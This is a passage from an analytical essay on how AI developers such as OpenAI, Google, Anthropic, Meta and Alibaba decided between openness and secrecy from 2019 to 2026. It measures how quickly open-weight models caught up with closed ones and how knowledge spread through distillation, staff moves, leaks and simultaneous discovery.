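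OpenAI's reasons for closing GPT-3 are harder to determine than its reasons for delaying GPT-2. When it withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no product to protect, and it released the full model for free nine months later, so protecting sales explains little of the delay. It may have wanted publicity, since it announced its capped-profit company the following month. With GPT-3, the same controls that prevent misuse also let OpenAI charge for access. Shevlane pointed out that restricting access may have begun mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as an added benefit.

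One difference between the GPT-2 and GPT-3 policies seems to serve OpenAI's business more than it prevents misuse. OpenAI checked for signs of harm before releasing each larger version of GPT-2, and eventually released the full model to everyone. Its GPT-3 service had no such final stage, so if OpenAI found little harm, it could admit more customers without ever publishing the weights. Altman had promised in 2015 that OpenAI's AI would be open source and usable by everyone, and a service could meet only the second part of that promise.

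### Why so little harm was visible

OpenAI had worried that GPT-2 would cause a flood of fake news, but nobody noticed one. This is evidence that the lab overestimated the model's danger. People could download the full version from late 2019, so the delay can't explain why they did so little harm with it afterwards. Better defences probably don't explain it either, because OpenAI's own detector wasn't accurate enough to rely on.

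But misuse would have been hard to find, because the detectors were unreliable and OpenAI couldn't see what people did with downloaded weights. A spammer who used GPT-2 successfully would have had no reason to say so, and a reader who recognised the text as spam wouldn't have known that GPT-2 had generated it.

Much stronger models have since made it easier to do what OpenAI feared. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that, in experiments, AI-written material can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. It also found that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. Clumsy writing was therefore probably not the only thing holding propagandists back in 2019. They also need accounts that look genuine and an audience that pays attention, which a language model doesn't automatically provide. Investigators may also be missing more cases as the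 writing improves, as OpenAI expected.

This case shows that a developer can badly misjudge a new kind of misuse even when it is trying to be careful. Withholding a more dangerous model may still be worthwhile. A model that helps someone break into computers, for example, can do damage without having to persuade anybody.

Looking back five years later, Clark, who had helped write the original announcement, warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). He had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but he now urged extreme caution about giving governments new powers, because they rarely give them back. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor how AI affects society. If they had been doing so when OpenAI released GPT-2, there might now be a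 reliable estimate of how often people misused it.

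## GPT-4 and the spread of closed publication, 2022–2026

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published a long paper on the model's size, design and training data. When it launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld those details too. Google had begun holding back its research a month earlier. Meta, the best-known defender of open models, later kept its strongest ones closed and then released some again.

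### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many pages of test results. For instance, GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 percent.

"GPT-4 Technical Report" describes how OpenAI built the model in only a few sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a design Google published in 2017. It learned to predict text from public and licensed data, and OpenAI then trained it further using people's judgements of its answers. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", OpenAI gave no further details about the model, including its size, the hardware and computing power used, the training data or the training method.

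OpenAI limited what it disclosed even in its graphs. One shows that OpenAI had used smaller models, trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing, to predict how well GPT-4 would learn. That was useful to any rival planning an expensive training run. But the horizontal axis sets GPT-4's computing at 1, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI used.

OpenAI did promise in the report to give more technical details to outside advisers, who would help it weigh its two concerns against the scientific value of openness. It also published a long description of GPT-4's risks and released its software for testing models. Its 2018 Charter had led people to expect roughly this shift toward sharing less about how to build AI and more about safety.

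Other researchers had to guess how GPT-4 was built. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized the GPT-4 report for omitting almost everything needed to understand the design. One of its calculations implied that OpenAI would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, while the largest training set anyone had previously reported was 1.4 trillion.

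### Sutskever puts competition first

The day after the launch, The Verge published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful, and that he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. *Incoming hot take on this Verge article* reproduces the passage.

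Sutskever gave competition and safety as OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became capable of more harm.

In 2023, OpenAI's own chief scientist thought competition was a stronger reason for secrecy than safety. A company could want a lead so that it can use it for safety work, but he didn't say that in the interview, and he described the new secrecy as a sign of a maturing field. His statement that "we were wrong" is also odd, because he had told his co-founders in 2016 that the openness would be temporary.

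Critics said the decision betrayed OpenAI's founding principles and made its work harder to replicate. Some thought it would also make safeguards harder to develop, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI objected most to OpenAI withholding details of the training data, because people need to know what a model learned from to judge where they shouldn't use it. The "hot take" used Sutskever's argument against him, saying that if AI will be too powerful for ordinary people to have, that is also a reason not to let a for-profit company control it.

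The safety reason fits some of the omissions better than others. A cheaper training method could help a careless developer build something dangerous. A list of the websites in the training data wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it might help a competitor or someone suing OpenAI. Sutskever told The Verge that training data was a kind of technology and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the model's size. Novelists and The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement later that year.

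### Google changes its rules

The Transformer lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others, and it trains efficiently on large numbers of chips. Eight Google researchers described it in a public paper, and OpenAI adopted it for every GPT model (the T stands for "transformer").

At a meeting in February 2023, Jeff Dean, the head of AI research at Google, told his staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He said that from then on, Google would share a discovery only after turning it into a product. The Washington Post reported this in May, citing two people who knew about the meeting.

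Dean's complaint is good evidence that publishing helps rivals, since Google had lost by it. But the new rule looks commercial. If Google had been worried mainly about danger, it would have made publication depend on the results of safety tests rather than on a product launch, which doesn't guarantee that a method is safe for others to use.

Google DeepMind, which Google formed that April by merging its two main AI labs, later tightened the rules further. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make Gemini, Google's main model, look worse than other models. One researcher said they couldn't imagine it publishing the Transformer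 paper now. Google DeepMind replied that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

A six-month delay is mild by MIRI's standards. The reluctance to publish unflattering papers is more troubling, because users could learn about a model's faults from them, and withholding them doesn't slow competitors.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, in the journal Nature but didn't release the code. One of its executives said openly that the company had to balance scientists' access against the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Hundreds of scientists protested, and that November Google DeepMind released the code, with the weights available only to academics.

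Google hasn't closed everything. Since February 2024 it has released the weights of Gemma, a family of models smaller than Gemini.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company was wary of publishing from the start. It shared safety research but said in March 2023 that it generally didn't publish work on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

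Anthropic had also withheld a finished model. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

A commercial motive doesn't easily explain this. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which turned out to be OpenAI's ChatGPT. (The account is Anthropic's own, though, and the model may not have been ready for customers.)

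The delay didn't prevent a race. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives worried in November 2022 that a rival would release a chatbot before them, and they had staff get ChatGPT ready in about two weeks. If Anthropic was one of the rivals they had in mind, its private restraint didn't reassure them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back because they can see each other holding back, so an unannounced pause can't lead others to do the same.

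### Meta decides model by model

Meta began releasing its Llama models in February 2023. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open source was the best path for AI. He said that outside scrutiny would make open models safer, and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's technology as it had depended on Apple's phones. He also pointed out that giving Llama away didn't hurt Meta's revenue, because the company didn't rely on selling access to models as its closed rivals did (Fortune, 2025).

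Zuckerberg's position was changing by July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta had just set up a new lab and began to favour models it could keep private and charge for, Jewish World Review reported. When the lab released its first major model, Muse Spark, in spring 2026, Meta kept the weights private.

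The closure lasted only a few months. On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay published that day, Zuckerberg argued that the biggest danger from AI was too much control in one place. He told Axios that this worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, gave another explanation for the release, which was that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness might help it regain momentum and win political support.

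Meta didn't return to a general promise of openness. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and wouldn't say whether it would release the weights. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026) called the strongest American open model by quite some margin in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. But Meta had launched a newer family, Muse Wonder, three days earlier.

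According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. Zuckerberg has promised to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If the board uses that power, outsiders will have some way to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

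### Alibaba opens its flagship once

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, has released many open-weight models under the name Qwen since 2023. It kept its largest models, called Max, for paying customers until August 2026, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, attributed the decision to the success of other Chinese companies, which had shown that cheap open models could win customers.

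On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Only one earlier Max model had been open, so this was a return to Alibaba's usual policy. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, nevertheless contrasted the launch with "earlier Qwen flagships". Alibaba promised to release smaller models from the same generation, but none had appeared by the following day, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

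Alibaba's launch post doesn't mention releasing the weights of Qwen4-Max or give a reason for withholding them. To limit misuse, the company removed training data that would have improved the model's hacking skills, and added training to reduce the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. These precautions would make an open release safer, so they don't explain the closure. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than two weeks earlier, so anyone looking for a dangerous model could already download a strong candidate.

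### OpenAI releases weights again

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that rivalled some of OpenAI's best. Less than two weeks later, Sam Altman said in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new approach. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't a top priority. He also expected OpenAI's lead to shrink, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*.

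That August OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it retrained the larger one on biology and cybersecurity material to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and concluded that the model stayed below its threshold for high risk. This was a better test than any OpenAI had done for GPT-2, because it measured what people could do with the weights after changing them.

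Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept it closed. OpenAI had therefore only partly reversed its policy. It would give away a useful model while selling a better one, and it still didn't disclose either model's training data.

Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, had expected everyone to agree by now that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI and Meta have both since released weights again. He could still be right about AGI, since both companies are choosing which models to release.

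### Why companies publish at all

Researchers build their careers on published work, so a company that forbids publishing may struggle to hire them. A former Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that not being able to publish was a career killer. Papers and free models also win a company goodwill, and outside programmers who build on its technology may later become customers.

A company can also publish to weaken a rival. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so both can benefit if AI models become cheap. According to Lv, Qwen3.8-Max cost about $6 per million output tokens in August 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50.

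Like Moonshot, Alibaba has looked for ways to earn money from open weights. It was reportedly planning to take a share of what large commercial users earned with its next open model (TechNode, *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model*, 2026). Muse Spark Open's licence is free for many developers but also has commercial limits.

In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg presented Meta's self-interest as a reason to trust it. A company that profits from openness has little reason to abandon it, unlike one that is merely being generous. The argument is fair as long as the company's interests stay the same, but Meta's changed within about a year, once it had models it hoped to charge for.

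### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks companies' disclosure from year to year. It gives each company's flagship model one point for each of 100 indicators the company satisfies, such as disclosing the sources of its training data or the results of its risk tests. A high score doesn't mean that the model is safe.

The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the rise came from the researchers asking companies to submit reports in 2024. In response, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators.

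Part of the fall also reflects changes in the method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new indicators on data collection, usage and monitoring, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. All three scored below average, but leaving them out would raise the average only to about 45. The effect of the new indicators is harder to isolate. Six of the 13 companies didn't submit a report, so the researchers prepared reports for them.

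Some companies' scores fell much more than the average. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta had ranked first in 2023, with Llama 2. Companies in general were most secretive about their training data and computing, both of which OpenAI had left out of the GPT-4 report.

Stanford's AI Index is a separate publication that collects AI statistics from many sources each year and doesn't score companies' transparency itself. Its 2026 edition repeats the fall from 58 to 40, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. The two publications therefore provide only one measurement, which dates from late 2025, before Meta's return to open weights.

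### Did closing slow the race?

Dean's complaint suggests that withholding papers slows rivals somewhat. If OpenAI had published full details of how it built GPT-4, others would presumably have matched the model sooner, though this leaves open how long such leads last.

But OpenAI had already set off a race with ChatGPT without publishing the model's weights or code. Google's management declared a "code red". According to The New York Times, Google then considered accepting more risk when releasing AI products and created a faster route through its internal fairness reviews. Rivals could react like this without knowing how ChatGPT worked, because they could see that millions of people wanted it.

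Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model predicts this kind of corner-cutting. A company that keeps its methods secret while promoting its product reveals the information most likely to speed up its rivals. Anthropic took this into account in its 2022 decision, since it held back the product as well as the research.

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition, according to the risk description it released with the model. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the effect. OpenAI had already spent about six months on safety work, which is some evidence that it used its lead as the race argument recommends, but it didn't wait another six. Microsoft, its main investor, had been running GPT-4 inside its Bing chatbot since February.

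Closed weights also don't stop rivals from learning from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, as Meta did when it made Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark. Competitors can do the same with a model they can reach only through a paid service. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models. This lobbying suggests that they don't think keeping their weights private is enough.

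Anthropic's experience is the strongest evidence about whether a lead gives a developer time for safety work. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Although Anthropic was one of the leading developers and had kept its weights and most of its capability research private throughout, it didn't believe it had enough of a lead to promise to stop.

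A supporter of secrecy could reply that this confirms the race argument, since close competitors make pausing difficult, and that leaders would have even less time if they published everything. If that is true, secrecy by individual companies hasn't been enough to let them pause, and they probably also need some agreement with their rivals.

Meta uses the same fear of competitors to argue for openness. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He was thinking of a race between countries, in which a pause by a careful American company seems to help China.

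### Does money explain the timing?

The table sets each decision beside the company's commercial position at the time and the reason it gave.

| Decision | Commercial position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | No product yet | To avoid speeding up AI |
| Google delays papers, February 2023 | ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business | Rivals were using its papers |
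| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's details, March 2023 | It had begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions six weeks earlier | Competition and safety |
| OpenAI releases gpt-oss, August 2025 | It faced strong free models and had a better one to sell | Its open-source strategy had been wrong |
| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed, spring 2026 | It wanted models it could charge for | Safety concerns, raised in 2025 |
| Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, November 2026 | Its AI sales were more than doubling each year | None in the launch post |

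Most of these decisions fit the commercial explanation. OpenAI closed its research just as ChatGPT became a business, and Microsoft had agreed that January to invest billions more. Alibaba's AI products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), so it had many paying customers to protect.

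Competitive position only partly predicts which companies keep their models closed. Meta reopened after falling behind, but Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though other models beat it on 12 of the 16 tests in its launch post. The commercial explanation can also become too flexible to test. If a company closes to protect sales and opens to win customers, no decision could count as evidence against a commercial motive.

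Anthropic's delay in 2022 is the clearest exception, because the company gave up an opportunity for no obvious commercial benefit. But Anthropic did not yet have customers or much revenue to lose, so the delay is weaker evidence of what the company would do now.

Selling AI does not always make a company secretive. On the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, according to Stanford CRFM. Business customers may insist on knowing where training data came from before they sign a contract. IBM, which scored highest, isn't competing to build the most powerful model, so it has fewer secrets that a rival would want.

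## How long secrets and leads have lasted, 2019–2026

A developer can lose its lead without losing its secrets. OpenAI never published how it built GPT-4, yet several companies now offer much stronger models. A developer can also keep its lead after its secrets get out, because a rival may know exactly how a model works and still lack the money or skill to build one. The argument for secrecy therefore depends partly on how long others have taken to match what a leading developer kept to itself. Since 2019, that delay has ranged from none to about two years.

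### Matching GPT-3, o1 and later models

Any figure for how long a lead lasted depends on what counts as a match. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models of different ages. For each open model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. The table uses his figures for o1 and Claude Fable 5.1. For hacking ability, the table relies on the judgement of Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models.

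| Closed advance | Comparable version | Delay | What "comparable" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Same size and similar average scores in Meta's tests |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months at most | Competitive with GPT-4 in Meta's tests |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Same level on the Progress Index |
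| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Similar hacking ability, in Lambert's judgement |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | Same level on the Progress Index |
| OpenAI's refutation of a mathematical hypothesis, October 2026 | Anthropic's refutation | None | Same result, found on the same day |

Two students copied GPT-2 within about six months. GPT-3 took almost four times as long, even though OpenAI had published its design, because it cost so much more to train. By February 2022, EleutherAI had reached only 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers who applied for them. BLOOM, which a large international collaboration released that July, was the first model of that size that anyone could download. By then OpenAI had spent six months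 selling a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, so the open models had caught up only with the older version.

OpenAI was much more secretive about o1, and its lead was much shorter. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But it announced that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) and with more time spent reasoning.

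DeepSeek then developed and published its own method. It rewarded an existing model for correct answers to problems such as mathematics and coding, and the model learned to reason at length. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a difficult American mathematics competition, and the full version of o1 scored 79.2. OpenAI had released the full version in December, so by that comparison its lead lasted less than seven weeks.

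These two cases show that cost and motivation can matter more than whether the method is public. They don't show that secrecy shortens a lead, because in 2020 few organisations thought an enormous language model was worth paying for, while by 2024 many well-funded companies were looking for the next improvement.

The case of Mythos Preview is harder to date. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to the timeline in Lambert's Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026). In a later essay, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming. Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI found a somewhat longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,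 with GLM-5.3 matching the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka found that several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175, which put the American open models about three months behind the Chinese ones. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323.

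Measuring the lag on release day gives the smallest figure, because the lag then grows until somebody publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind a month later, because no open model had overtaken it in that time.

Epoch AI measured the lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so its estimate includes the time spent waiting for new open models. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. To allow for errors in the scores, it repeatedly drew random samples of the test results and recalculated the index. If the open model beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch counted it as having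 caught up with that model.

The average lag was four months. The 5 percent rule favors open models, since uncertainty about the scores makes it easier for them to qualify. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, using the 5 percent rule.

That suggests the gap is widening slightly, but another method gives a different trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* considers only the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model. Their lag reached 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell as low as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This method leaves out the months between record-breaking releases, so the lag it measures can shrink while the average lag stays much the same.

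Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, as Epoch AI and Raschka both warn, and outsiders can time a lead only from the day a model becomes available.

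Mozilla estimated the gap between open and closed models using measurements of the longest tasks a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. It estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, in 4.4 months. If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about 7 hours. The difference may not matter to a customer whose tasks take two hours.

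### How knowledge gets out

Knowledge can also spread through published hints. OpenAI left the method out of its o1 announcement, but competitors still learned from it that the general approach worked and was worth spending money on. A company that wants customers or investors can hardly avoid giving such hints.

Researchers also change jobs. All eight researchers who wrote Google's Transformer paper had left the company by the end of 2023, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. California, where many of the leading developers are based, doesn't generally enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Departing researchers can't legally take confidential files, but they will remember which expensive experiments failed, and that can save a new employer months.

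Distillation requires only access to a stronger model's answers, so nobody has to change jobs. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They trained a small Meta model on these to make Alpaca, a passable chatbot, for less than $600. Later that year *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) reported that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

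A company can try to get around that limit by collecting far more answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, distillation may explain part of how open models keep up, but not how anyone would take the lead, since a company that relies on copying needs a stronger model to copy.

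A leak of weights is more serious because it gives outsiders the whole finished model at once. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers avoids that risk, but they may still be stolen.

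People certainly try to steal AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. Two incidents that became public in October 2026 are less clear.

On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. Even if the accusation is true, a hidden recorder would pick up plans and conversations, which might help a competitor but wouldn't give it a model.

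In the other incident, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents hadn't reached weights, source code or users' conversations, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testing. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

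Neither incident is known to have involved the theft of a model. The intrusion at Anthropic shows that outsiders could get into part of a leading developer's network, though companies usually guard their weights more closely than their business records. A developer that justifies secrecy by the danger of its models has to protect them from skilled thieves as well as ordinary customers.

### The same proof on the same day

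Secrecy can also fail without a leak if someone else makes the same discovery. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic released a refutation by an internal Claude model soon afterwards.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three switches. With n switches there are 2ⁿ possible settings. According to the hypothesis, any method that always works must take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero, so each added switch multiplies the work by at least a fixed factor. Both companies' models found methods whose exponent grows in proportion to n log log n/√(log n). This is slower than n, because log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough problems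 the new methods take fewer steps than the supposed minimum.

In its statement on the origins of *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic dates the core method to 16 October, says that the model had no human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its method on the same day and that the two papers give the same limit on running time.

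The dates come from inside the companies, and Anthropic published second, so outsiders can't confirm them from the order of publication. People can rework a proof quickly once they have seen it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two researchers posted simpler versions within two days of OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic released a long paper, with a computer-checkable version, at almost the same time as OpenAI, which fits its account that it already had the result.

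The two discoveries weren't entirely independent. Both models had presumably learned from much of the same published mathematics, and both companies use similar training methods. On 6 October, ten days before the discoveries, OpenAI had also released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Several of the problems were in theoretical computer science, including how to multiply matrices faster, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The release showed every competitor that AI could now solve such problems. It might also have offered a more specific hint, since Anthropic's paper cites research on tensors, which are closely connected with matrix multiplication. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any such influence.

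The lesson for someone deciding whether to keep a discovery secret holds despite these shared causes. If two companies have similar models and have read the same papers, one gains little by hiding a result the other is about to reach. But it is risky to generalise from one coincidence, because people notice when two companies solve the same problem on the same day and overlook the problems only one of them solved. A better test would be how many of OpenAI's 372 problems Anthropic's models could also have solved that month.

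Selling access to a model can make simultaneous discovery more common. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a pair of cryptographers at the University of California produced the two proofs in July 2026. Both efforts used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways, so they were less independent than the work at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a customer who keeps such a result secret has to assume that other customers can ask the same model about the same problem.

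### What a few months are worth

A proof is the easiest kind of discovery to repeat, because anyone who understands it can reproduce it. A company that learns how a rival trained its model still needs chips, data and engineers. A leader with more chips can reach a result first, but followers can often match it with less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index, at 148 compared with 150. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. If these estimates are about right, Moonshot needed less than a tenth of the computing.

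Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users, which developers see much less of when their models run on other people's computers. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has also argued that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

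A lead that never closes completely may be enough for a business, but the safety argument requires one long enough to cover a pause, because a developer that pauses uses up its lead. Bostrom imagined a leader stopping for six months to test its safety controls. If the others are four months behind and keep working at the same pace, they catch up before it finishes. The lag of open models overstates how long a leader could stop, because its closest rival is usually another company with closed models. Anthropic could have paused for months without an open model overtaking it, but OpenAI might have been only days behind.

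Even a temporary lead of a few months can do a lot of good if somebody uses it to prepare. Anthropic kept developing AI after it built Mythos Preview, but it gave the model to companies and other organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. In its announcement, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread. This gave defenders some time before GLM-5.3 came out, less than five months after the announcement.

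### What open weights add to the danger

One argument for open weights is that they allow uses a closed service can't offer. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Open models are also often cheaper. In Mozilla's September comparison, one came within two points of Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30 percent of the price.

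These are real benefits, but most of the argument about danger concerns the largest models. A rule against releasing the weights of a model that can break into computer networks wouldn't affect a farmer's plant-disease app, but it would affect companies that want a cheap, capable model they can run themselves. Supporters of such a rule have to show that the most capable open models do enough extra harm to justify that loss.

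When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024, few studies had measured this extra harm, or marginal risk. GLM-5.3 is a more serious test than GPT-2 was, because its abilities are useful to criminals and anyone can download it. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

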